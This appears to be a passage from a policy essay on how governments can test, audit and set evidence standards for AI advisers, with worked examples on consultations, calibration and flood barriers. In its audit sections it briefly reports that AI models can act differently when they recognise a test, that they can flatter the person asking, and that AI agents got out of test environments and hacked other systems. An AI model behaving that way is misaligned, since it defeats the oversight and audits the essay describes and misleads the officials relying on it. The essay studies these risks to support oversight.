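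In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped AI judges more than consultancy did on coding and logic problems in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. For Millbrook's parents, one good written critique may help nearly as much as a long exchange, provided the official checks it against the planning register.

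*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier study in which people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who started with the right answer and then heard a lone adviser argue for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end. A minister who reads one confident AI memo is in a similar position, which is a good reason to routinely show her the opposing case.

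All these experiments used questions with known answers, but whether a school should close has no known answer to check against. In the debates with human judges, both sides also used the same model. A council with a much stronger system than the parents might win with a weaker case, so access to the same system matters here too.

### Five thousand letters

AI also makes it easier to object. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that governments often limit demand by making their processes hard to use, and that complaint and legal routes assume few of the people entitled to use them will. He points to surges in applications and complaints at twelve government services around the world, though he accepts that AI may not be the only cause. *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the Welsh county has already changed its complaints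 policy in response.

Consultations face fraud as well as high volumes of responses. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a press report of a University of Edinburgh study of a British consultation on vaping in October 2023. The health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. Counting every response would have put support at roughly 19%. Most of the fake replies answered multiple-choice questions, which a simple script can do without a language model.

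A consultation is much harder to swamp if it counts arguments rather than people. If 5,000 people write to the council about Millbrook and 1,500 mention the new homes, the council can respond to all 1,500 by rerunning the analysis once and publishing one answer. It then hardly matters whether a parent or a chatbot wrote a letter, as long as the letter identifies an assumption and proposes an alternative. Many of the AI-written letters will come from people who could never have written a formal objection before, and the council has no good reason to discourage them.

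An AI system could also produce 5,000 different objections. The council could run all of them automatically, because reruns take few resources, and have the official write individual reasons only for those that change the result or are central to somebody's case. For each of the others, a line in the record would show that it made no difference. Some limit of this kind is probably lawful, but the council couldn't just argue that objections are a burden, because NICE made that argument in Eisai and lost.

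Sorting the letters is the weak point, because the council would probably use an AI system, which may merge an unusual letter into a common theme. It could lose, for example, a letter from a bus driver who knows that the bridge floods every winter. Somebody at the council should read a random sample of the original letters and every letter the system could not place.

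## How can an AI adviser be audited, and by whom?

Millbrook's parents could test one recommendation, but they could not see whether the same adviser had made similar mistakes in the county's other decisions. That requires an audit, in which someone independent of the adviser's makers and users examines the adviser against criteria set beforehand. State auditors already examine policy models and government algorithms, and many of their methods would also work on an AI adviser.

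### What state auditors already check

The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2022) divides a review into eight areas. The reviewer starts with risk, which depends on the model's purpose and how much error would be acceptable in the decision. The other areas are the controls around the model, the choice of methods, how well the analysts applied them, the data, the assumptions, the uncertainty, and how officials use the results.

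Some of the checks are practical tests. The reviewer can rebuild the calculation in different software and compare the results, or enter implausible inputs to see whether the model still responds sensibly. She can also back-test the model by running it on past data and comparing the output with what happened.

Under the framework, reviewers should also look for signs that users have "unduly influenced" a model or picked favourable assumptions to get the result they expected. This is hard to prove with a spreadsheet, because an official can try five growth rates and save only the last. It is easier with an AI adviser if the department logs every question, because an auditor can then see whether someone asked repeatedly and filed only the last answer.

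Other checks in the framework need changing, such as whether the reviewer can draw a simple picture of the model or describe it in lay terms, which nobody can do for a language model's billions of parameters. Auditors may also lack the skills they need. Even for ordinary models, the National Audit Office bought outside help under a £96,000 contract that ran from January 2023 to March 2025 (*Specialist model assurance support*, 2023).

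### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) set requirements that an algorithm could fail, whereas the British framework is deliberately not a checklist, so a model can't fail it outright. The Dutch government had no such requirements, so the court drew them up in consultation with government organisations. They cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics and general IT controls, such as the rules on who can access and change a system.

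The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the list to nine algorithms then in use and found that only three met all the basic requirements. The auditors chose the nine for their effect on people, their risk and their spread across different parts of government. Of the three that passed, one assesses whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments.

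The six failures had more to do with poor management than with the mathematics of the algorithms. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The migration directorate and the national identity office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, and the identity office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. A ministry that rents an AI adviser from a company could easily have the same problems as the identity office.

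The Netherlands Court of Audit can recommend changes, but ministers decide whether to make them. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the state secretary for digitisation acted immediately, but the Court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off a tool for assessing personal care budget applications, its staff were left with more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse.

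The Court's larger survey in 2024, which found 433 AI systems, few of them in the public register, also covered risk. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that about half of the 433 had not been properly assessed. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) applies "almost half" only to the systems in regular use, of which there were at least 120. Even on the narrower reading, more than 50 systems in regular use had not been properly assessed.

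### Six tests of the advice itself

The Dutch requirements mainly show whether an organisation has its algorithm under control. An auditor has to ask an AI adviser questions to find out whether it gives good advice. Six tests cover most of the faults described so far.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Ask the same question at least 30 times | Answers that depend on chance | A mistake the system makes every time |
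| Reword | Ask in ten different wordings, and give the data once as text and once as a chart | Answers that depend on phrasing or format | A slant common to every wording |
| Reverse the preference | Ask half the time as a supporter of the policy and half as an opponent | Sycophancy | A lean that stays the same whoever asks |
| Plant an error | Change one figure in a copy of a source | Uncritical copying | Kinds of error the auditor did not think of |
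| Use only later events | Score forecasts of events after the training data ends | Apparent skill that was really memory | Whether advice about a policy's effects is right |
| Trace claims | Check a random sample of claims against their sources | Invented or misread evidence | Evidence the adviser left out |

The auditor needs enough runs to distinguish a fault from chance. Suppose the toll city's adviser recommends the charge in 80 of 100 runs when a supporter asks and in 60 of 100 when an opponent asks. The gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the adviser is almost certainly adjusting its advice to suit the person asking. With only 20 runs for each asker, the margin would be about 28 points and the same gap could be chance.

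The auditor might plant an error by changing the 5% figure to 50% in one table of the study it comes from, leaving the text alone. A careful analyst would notice that the table and the text disagree. The adviser may notice too, may use the 5% without comment, or may base its advice to the council on the 50%. Planted errors are usually cruder than real ones, so an adviser that spots them all may still miss the flaws in a badly designed study.

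An adviser could also pass because it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the main reasons to distrust tests of finished models. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, found in joint work with OpenAI that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. An auditor can reduce the risk by altering real questions from the department's log and mixing them into ordinary work.

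An adviser could pass all six tests and still be biased. It might always recommend subsidies over regulation, whoever asks and however they ask, and support every recommendation with real studies that it reports accurately. To detect this, the auditor needs an outside comparison, such as what several human experts recommend from the same documents.

Auditors also need to write down beforehand what counts as passing, so that the supplier can't argue afterwards about what the test was for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that AI developers state their safety claims and outside evaluators try to prove them false. A department could borrow the method by stating, for example, that reversing the asker's preference changes fewer than 5% of recommendations.

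### How many claims to check

Tracing claims takes the most human time, so auditors will want to check only a sample. The draft AI policy that South Africa withdrew had 67 references, of which at least six did not exist. If an auditor checks 10 at random, she misses all six only if every one of them is among the 57 she leaves out. The probability of that is

57/67 × 56/66 × 55/65 × 54/64 × 53/63 × 52/62 ≈ 0.36

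She therefore finds at least one false reference 64% of the time. Checking 20 raises this to 89%, and checking 30 to 98%.

Checking 30 of a document's 67 references is enough to show a problem if six are false, but if only one is false, the sample will include it only 45% of the time. Since one invented study can be enough to discredit a policy, it is sensible to check every reference in a list this short. Finding even one false reference in a sample should also lead to a full check, because it means that nobody checked properly and there are probably more.

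Sampling makes more sense when there are thousands of claims to check. If an auditor checks n claims at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the error rate is p, the chance of n clean checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

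Suppose a department's adviser writes 200 briefings a year with 40 factual claims in each, or 8,000 claims. If the auditor checks 300 and finds no errors, up to 1% of the claims may still be false, which is 80 a year. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors.

The rule is slightly too pessimistic when the sample is a large part of the whole. If an auditor checked 30 of 67 references and found none false, that result would be consistent with at most four false references among the 67, while the rule suggests nearly seven. The rule can be far too optimistic if the sample isn't random. For example, an auditor might check only the claims on the first page of each briefing, which officials probably already read most carefully.

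The same arithmetic applies to tests with planted errors, which usually use small samples. An adviser that spots all 10 planted errors could still miss about one in four such errors in wider use. The arithmetic also applies to forecasts, but a calibration test needs well over a hundred outcomes, and auditors have to wait for them.

### Auditing the set-up as well as the model

All these results apply only to the set-up the auditor tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that people can solve completely. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that this run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and that the same model scored 70.3% in the standard one. Claude Fable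 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, according to another of his posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A buyer could therefore have ranked either model first, depending on which Astra score they used.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model tools and feeds results back to it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). She added that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

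An audit of the toll city's adviser should therefore record the harness, its tools and the documents the system can search, as well as what the disclosure file already lists. It should also test the whole set-up through the screen the officials use, because a supplier's benchmark score comes from a set-up that the supplier chose and the city will probably never run.

### State audit offices and the European Commission

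A state audit office is the natural auditor for a department's use of AI. It already has a right to see the department's records, reports to parliament, and takes no money from the AI company. However, it sees little of the supplier. The Dutch auditors recommended that departments which outsource an algorithm put the agreements in writing and monitor them continuously. For an AI adviser, those agreements should also give the auditor the right to run tests.

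The European Commission can examine a supplier's systems more closely. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Act also lets the Commission, without the company's consent, demand technical access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it.

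Nobody yet knows how the Commission will use these powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

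The Commission examines whether a provider has met its duties and whether its model creates large-scale risks. A model could satisfy the Commission on both counts and still give a minister poor advice about tolls.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model for a few days just before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists tests that lasted from less than a week to two weeks. Apollo argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems in 2026, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work on their premises.

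Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

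METR's first large report under this arrangement assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of the company's models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

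Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed editing, but falls well short of the disclosure that the Dutch court demanded in its 2017 nitrogen ruling.

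OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, pays for the computing but not for the work, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

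Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

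Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Governments should treat Goodfire's findings as part of OpenAI's own quality control.

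| Auditor | Access | Publication | Who pays | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State audit office | The department's records; access to the supplier depends largely on the contract | Publishes its own report | Taxpayers | Recommendations, which ministers must answer in parliament |
| European Commission | Can demand access to the model, including source code | Must protect trade secrets | Taxpayers | Fines, restrictions or removal from the market |
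| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk teams | No veto, but the company can require redactions | No payment from Anthropic, which supplies free use of its models | Public disagreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed models, tests and records for six weeks | Redactions on request; nothing on internal-only models | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing | The full report goes to a board committee that can ask for delays |

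Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Bank examiners have more power, because they work for the government and can compel a bank to change. But their findings are confidential, so METR is more useful to the public in that respect. Working unpaid protects an evaluator's independence only as long as somebody else pays its staff. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including with money.

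The embedded evaluators can help a ministry establish whether a supplier's models deceive people or hide their reasoning, which a state audit office has little chance of finding out. None of these evaluators is testing whether a model gives sound advice on taxes or school closures. The state auditor will have to do that, using the evaluators' published reports as background.

### What follows a failed audit

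Evaluators can change a company's behaviour even without legal powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants stronger oversight of OpenAI, reports evidence from a court case that the company's Safety and Security Committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The campaigners note that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays.

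An audit can also have a softer result, which is public disagreement. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider can now ask Anthropic to explain the difference, though nothing compels it to answer.

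Companies also want time to respond before findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for its assessors include time to fix problems first. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but bad for a fault that affects advice, because ministers would go on using the adviser without knowing about it. A government contract should require the supplier to tell the department about such faults at once, even if the public has to wait.

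A department can decide before the audit begins what it will do if the adviser fails, and its response should match the fault. If the toll city's adviser fails the preference test, it should stop making recommendations but can go on sorting consultation replies. If it invents sources, somebody should check every reference until the adviser passes again. The city should also review the advice it has already received, which it can do only if it kept the disclosure files.

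### When an update voids the audit

An audit that takes eleven weeks may finish after the supplier has replaced the model. METR (2026) faced a smaller version of this problem when Anthropic revised its February risk report after METR had reviewed it. METR published an updated review beside the original and promised another if the final text changed anything that affected its opinion. METR also plans to periodically repeat the joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, regardless of what the companies release.

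A department needs both rules. A new model version should void the whole audit, because it could change the result of any of the six tests. New standing instructions should void the rewording and preference tests, and usually the reruns. Adding documents to the collection the adviser searches should void the planted-error and claim-tracing tests, but it has little effect on forecasts made without those documents.

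A developer may update a model without announcing it or changing the model's name. To detect this, the auditor can keep a private set of, say, 200 questions and put them to the adviser every week. Suppose two runs of the audited version gave different recommendations on 8 questions, which is its normal variation. If a later run differs from the audited answers on 28, something important has changed, since chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the audit should lapse until the auditor has found out what happened. If the later run differs on 9, the audit can stand.

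Checking a sample of answers can miss a change in the adviser. By the rule of three, an update that leaves 200 sampled answers unchanged could still affect 1.5% of questions, and it might alter only the advice on a subject that the sample doesn't include. The audit should therefore also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if the check finds no change.

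## How strict should the standard be for a given decision?

Reruns, planted errors and a new audit every six months would be worth the trouble for advice on a national tax but not for advice on a parking notice. A department therefore has to decide how much evidence to require for each decision. A simple rule that weather forecasters have long used for a related problem is a good starting point, although it ignores several things that matter to governments.

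### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a flood barrier costs £20 million and would prevent £100 million of damage. If the chance of a flood is 10%, going without the barrier costs £10 million on average, which is less than building it. If the chance is 30%, going without it costs £30 million. The break-even point is 20%, so the government should build the barrier if the chance of a flood is higher than that.

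In general, if protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth buying when the probability of harm exceeds C/L. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, written for the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 10%. This rule differs slightly from the earlier calculation about restricting a chemical, because a flood barrier costs the same whether or not a flood comes.

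Now suppose an AI adviser puts the chance of a flood at 25%. That is above the threshold, so building seems to be the right choice. But in the department's records, events to which this adviser gave a 25% chance have happened only 15% of the time. At 15%, the expected damage is £15 million, and the corrected advice is not to build. Following the uncorrected figure would waste £5 million on average, so checking the adviser's calibration could be worth at most £5 million for this one decision.

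The correction is unreliable when the record is short. If the 15% comes from six floods in 40 forecasts, the true rate could be from about 7% to 29%, a range that includes the threshold. By the formula used earlier for claims made with 80% confidence, detecting that events forecast at 25% happen only 15% of the time takes about 132 resolved forecasts.

The same fault would not matter if the barrier cost £5 million, because the threshold would then be 5% and the government should build whether the probability is 15% or 25%. Calibration evidence is therefore most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold and a mistake would be expensive. An official should work out the threshold before asking how accurate the adviser is.

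### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares acting now with never acting, so it misses the value of waiting when a decision is irreversible. Suppose a reservoir would cost £200 million, flood a wooded valley and prevent a water shortage in the 2040s that would cost £800 million. The adviser puts the chance of that shortage at 30%, which is above the 25% threshold, so the rule favours building.

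But suppose new water meters would show within three years whether the town needs the reservoir, and the delay would add £30 million to the bill. Building now costs £200 million whether or not the town needs it. Waiting costs £30 million, plus £200 million in the 30% of cases where the town does need it, for an average of £90 million. In the other 70% of cases, the valley is not flooded. The gain from waiting would be smaller if the meters gave a less certain answer.

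The rule also adds up everyone's losses as if one person bore them. A barrier that saves a city £100 million may push the water onto thirty farms, and the total doesn't show whether anyone compensates the farmers. The rule doesn't account for rights either. A government may not detain a thousand people without trial, even if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of holding them.

When protection depends on people's cooperation, false alarms can also make later warnings less effective. At a threshold of 20%, as many as four warnings in five can be false alarms, and people who have evacuated for nothing may stay at home the next time. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the rule and found that warnings can do more good if the forecaster sets the threshold higher than C/L. The gain was largest when forecasts were often highly confident and people were moderately intolerant of false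 alarms.

### When doubt forbids action, and when it can't

The EU's Habitats Directive, the law behind the Dutch nitrogen dispute, rejects this kind of weighing for protected nature. Its test comes from *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004 — Case C-127/02* (2004), a ruling on licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea. According to the legal database Lexploria, a Dutch deputy minister had dismissed an objection in 2001 because nobody had shown grounds for serious concern about irreversible damage.

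The EU's Court of Justice reversed the burden of proof. Authorities may approve a project only if they are certain that it won't harm the site, meaning that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains", according to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. The directive allows exceptions, for instance when there is no alternative, the public interest is overriding and the state compensates for the damage.

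In terms of the cost-loss rule, the court set the threshold close to zero. No AI adviser could meet that test through its track record. Even if it had called 300 projects harmless and been right every time, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. An AI adviser could help by finding evidence for ecologists to check themselves.

In an emergency, waiting for stronger evidence can do harm. If infections double every four days, they grow about elevenfold during a two-week check of the adviser. If ministers had demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt before a lockdown, they would in effect have chosen to let the epidemic grow. Delaying a decision on new dredgers is different, because the mudflat stays much as it was in the meantime.

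A government can still test its AI adviser before an emergency and check the advice soon after acting on it. It can also start with the measures that are easiest to undo, and set each one to expire unless somebody has done the missing checks.

### Policy advice under current AI rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are built into regulated products. The others have uses that appear on a list covering eight areas, such as policing, education and public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this list exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

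Most of the listed uses concern decisions about individuals. For example, a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim for care benefits is high-risk, but an AI system that recommends cutting those benefits for everyone is not on the list.

The clearest examples are about migration. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classes a system that scores one traveller's health risk as high-risk, but not one that flags a whole incoming group, so that everyone on a flight has to quarantine. A system that forecasts migration flows from anonymous data is not high-risk either. The Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* covers courts and elections but not general policy advice. Some policy work may still be included, since the Commission mentions redrawing constituency boundaries as a way to influence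 an election.

A system's classification does not depend on whether a minister takes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that a supplier can't escape the rules just by requiring a person to approve the output. Policy advice falls outside the list because of its subject.

A general-purpose system could still count as high-risk, because the European Commission treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. An AI system that advises a ministry might therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements because it could also assess benefit claims. Its supplier could avoid this by clearly ruling out such uses.

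These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, and by October 2026 only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions.

American federal rules are broader. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from OMB, the White House budget office, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect in areas such as health and safety. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that agencies have to look at how they use the output, not at the technology.

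An AI recommendation on a limit for air pollution could therefore qualify. The safeguards include testing before use, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025), and an agency must stop using a system if it can't reduce the risks enough. But an agency can avoid these requirements by calling the AI's advice one input among many. The memo excludes national security systems. It also gives the public no rights, so a citizen can't use it to demand the tests.

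*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on the "woke AI" order, comes closest to a rule on calibration. It requires language models that agencies buy to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Agencies must request basic documents about the model and may ask for accuracy scores on ambiguous questions. They do not have to check whether the model's stated uncertainty matches its results, and suppliers give the documents to the agency, not to the public. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

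Britain's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, offers civil servants ten principles, including meaningful human control, openness and choosing the right tool for the job. It doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be for a particular decision. The Aqua Book comes closer with its rule that checking should match the risk, but it was written mainly with ordinary models in mind.

The gap is therefore widest for advice that affects everybody a little. The reason is that a person refused a benefit has few defences, while a new tax is scrutinised by parliament, the press and voters at the next election. But parliament can test the advice behind a tax only if it can see it, and none of these AI rules guarantees that it can.

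### A graded scheme

The following scheme is a proposal that combines the requirements discussed so far. No government has adopted it.

| Level | Example | Calibration evidence | Disclosure | Right to contest | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | A background briefing | None, but somebody checks the facts in a random sample | Save the question and answer, and state that AI helped | A named official corrects mistakes | A yearly sample across all minor uses of the adviser |
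| 2. Reversible | A six-month toll trial | Past forecasts of the same kind, scored against the base rate | Publish the disclosure file before the decision | Written objections, a working copy of any code, and specific replies | The six tests, once for each version |
| 3. Large or costly to reverse | Closing a school | About 130 resolved forecasts near the threshold, or an independent estimate | The file, plus what officials advised without AI | Access to the same system, paid reruns, and no vote before the reply | The six tests on this decision's own question and documents |
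| 4. Irreversible | Drowning a valley | A track record is not enough, so people confirm each essential claim by a method outsiders can check | Everything, with confidential material shown to an independent checker | As for level 3, plus money for the objectors' own expert | A second team answers the question without the adviser |

Someone other than the official who wants the decision should set the level. The level depends on how the government uses the advice, as in the American memo, and a minister's signature does not lower it, as in the EU guidelines. If one adviser contributes to hundreds of minor briefings on the same subject, the department should treat them together as level 2 or 3, because small biases in its advice add up.

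In an emergency, ministers can act before the checks are complete. The advice then lapses after, say, 21 days unless somebody has done them.

Even level 1 requires a saved question and answer, because nobody can reconstruct them later. American agencies may already have a legal duty to keep them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how to decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records.

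### A toll trial and a reservoir

Suppose the toll city plans to try its £4 charge for six months, spending £2 million on cameras. Its adviser gives a 70% chance that traffic will fall by at least 15%. This is level 2.

The council finds a dozen earlier traffic forecasts by the same version of the adviser, far too few to show that it is well calibrated but enough to reveal a gross error. It publishes the disclosure file, counts the traffic again after a shopkeeper mentions the roadworks, and writes down that it will drop the charge if traffic falls by less than 10%. Weak evidence is acceptable here because the trial will supply better evidence, and a mistake would cost at most £2 million of public money. The shopkeeper may disagree, since a shop that goes bankrupt during the trial won't reopen when the charge ends. The council could review the trial after three months or compensate the shops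 that lose most.

The reservoir is a level 4 decision. Nobody can have a track record on water demand in the 2040s, so the adviser's 30% counts as a suggestion to investigate. Engineers build a demand model that anyone can run, and a second team that has not seen the adviser's answer estimates a 20% chance of a shortage, below the 25% threshold. The objectors' expert points out that the town's pipes lose a fifth of their water. The council repairs the pipes, installs the meters and postpones the decision for three years. If the adviser was right, the town will have lost £30 million but will still have time to build.

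### A veto for the status quo

Critics could object that this scheme makes it easy to block anything new, because opponents of the reservoir can always ask for another test, while the decision not to build needs none. The objection is serious because doing nothing can be dangerous too. If there were a 15% chance that the £800 million shortage came during the three-year delay, the average cost of waiting would rise by £120 million, from £90 million to £210 million, and building now would be slightly cheaper.

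The remedy is to treat doing nothing as one of the options. The department should publish a projection of what happens without the reservoir, with the same disclosure and right to contest it, and objectors should have a fixed period to respond. A delay that cannot be undone also belongs at level 4. The scheme would still slow some good decisions, because checking takes time and delay usually benefits opponents of change.

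The Habitats Directive deliberately favours the status quo when the evidence is uncertain. Lawmakers openly decided that protected nature deserves this, and a government that disagrees can try to change the law. An official who demands the same certainty before a toll trial also favours the status quo, but nobody has authorised that choice.

### Hiding a choice behind a machine

The opposite objection is that loose standards let ministers present a political choice as the adviser's finding. This could easily happen with the flood barrier. If the government values the prevented damage at £150 million instead of £100 million, perhaps because it counts the distress of the people flooded, the threshold falls to about 13%, and a 15% chance of flooding is enough to justify building. As with the chemical, the decision depends on a value that no adviser can supply.

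Ministers should therefore state the threshold, the value of the loss and who bears it before they see the adviser's answer, as the county council did when it set its limits for closing a school. The adviser then estimates the probability, and anyone who dislikes the result can see whether to dispute the estimate or the threshold. A minister could still choose the threshold after guessing what the adviser will find. Publishing the threshold with a date makes that harder, and the saved questions would show whether anyone had asked the adviser earlier.

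This also removes much of the temptation to call the adviser merely "one input". For any decision at level 3 or above, the department has to show what its officials recommended without AI, so parliament can see whether the AI's advice changed the outcome.

### Perfection or the comparator

A department can judge an AI adviser against its comparator, meaning whatever the department would realistically use instead. No adviser, human or AI, would meet a standard of perfection.

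The cost-loss rule shows why this approach is appealing. Suppose 100 towns must each decide whether to build a £20 million barrier, and 15 of them will flood.

| Method | Barriers built | Floods missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 15 | £1,500 million |
| Officials alone | 25 | 7 | £1,200 million |
| AI adviser | 30 | 3 | £900 million |
| Perfect foresight | 15 | 0 | £300 million |

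Rejecting the adviser in favour of the officials would cost £300 million, even though its critics could point to the 18 needless barriers it orders and the three floods it misses. Meteorologists put such results on a scale from 0, the best anyone could do without a forecast, to 1, perfect foresight. The officials score 0.25 and the adviser 0.5.

Judging an AI adviser only against a comparator, such as the officials who now do the work, can also set the standard too low. If those officials are barely better than guesswork, the adviser can beat them and still be too unreliable to justify flooding a valley. Average accuracy doesn't show whether errors happen together. Officials in 100 towns will miss different floods in different years, but if every town uses the same adviser, it may miss floods in several towns during one storm, when they need to lend each other boats. The result depends on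 who chooses the comparator, since a supplier would have reason to pick an overworked team.

Comparing the adviser with a substitute is the better test for levels 1 to 3, provided that the department chooses the best substitute it could realistically use and scores both on the same questions. That substitute will often be officials working with the adviser, since the two together may do better than either alone. At level 4 the adviser should also have to meet an absolute standard. If neither the adviser nor the officials can show that losing the valley is necessary, the government should look for a choice it can reverse, such as mending the pipes.
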